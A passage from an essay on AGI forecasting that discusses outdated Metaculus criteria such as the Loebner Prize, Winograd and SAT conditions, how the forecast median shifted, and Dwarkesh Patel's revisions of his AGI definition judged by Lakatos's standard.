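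The organisers last held the Loebner Prize competition in 2019, in a different format without judges. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "Ambiguous". Jones and Bergen's results don't clearly settle the matter either, because their longest conversations lasted 15 minutes and their interrogators were not experts. Somebody would have to organise a suitable contest, and companies gain little by training their best model to pass for a person.

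The other criteria have also become outdated. A system scored 90.1% on the original Winograd sentences two months before the question opened, though the criterion asks for a harder version. Models that learn from much of the internet have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a system could be excellent at mathematics and still break the limit on SAT exams in its training data. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* thought it would be amusing if a text-based system failed only because it couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge.

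The median would have moved later even if forecasters had learned only that the question was still open. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance to a date before 9 January 2026, 50% to one before 19 April 2027 and 75% to one before 5 June 2030. Once January 2026 had passed without a result, the first 25% was ruled out, and half of the remaining 75% lay before the old 62.5% mark, which falls between April 2027 and June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the new median is around November 2028, slightly later than the July 2026 forecast. So the later date is not a sign that AI progress had slowed.

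### Expecting to be wrong again

A standard can become a poor one if nobody changes it, so revising it may be right. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, defends some of his own revisions in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He accepts that optimists are often right to complain about moving goalposts. But he says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that there was more to intelligence and to work than he had realised.

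Patel still wants to know when AI will be able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, but he has changed his mind about which abilities would be enough. He once thought the main obstacles were general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning. Developers made progress on all three, but the jobs remained. He also admits that models have in many ways surpassed what he would previously have called AGI, so he has changed his definition too.

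Patel's evidence for the change is that AI companies earn far less than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers are paid each year. This is a useful check because he can't adjust it to suit his opinion. But it is indirect, since competition can keep prices low and firms may be slow to adopt even an excellent system. Patel dismisses slow adoption as an excuse, arguing that skilled immigrants join the economy quickly and that an AI able to do their work would be even easier to take on. But employers already know how to hire, supervise and dismiss people, and they have to work out how to do the same with AI.

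He expects to move the goalposts again. He predicts that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning, which means learning on the job as people do, and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but still won't have automated all knowledge work. He expects to say then that AGI also needs something else. This is honest and follows from his record, since someone who has wrongly identified the last obstacle several times should doubt that continual learning is the last one.

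His forecast is only partly progressive by Lakatos's criterion. He names a missing ability and predicts what will happen when models acquire some of it, and he would be wrong if they automated all knowledge work by 2030. But he calls whatever will still be missing after that "X, Y, and Z", which can stand for anything. He could make his next revision easier to judge by listing now which jobs he expects continual learning to automate and which he expects it not to.
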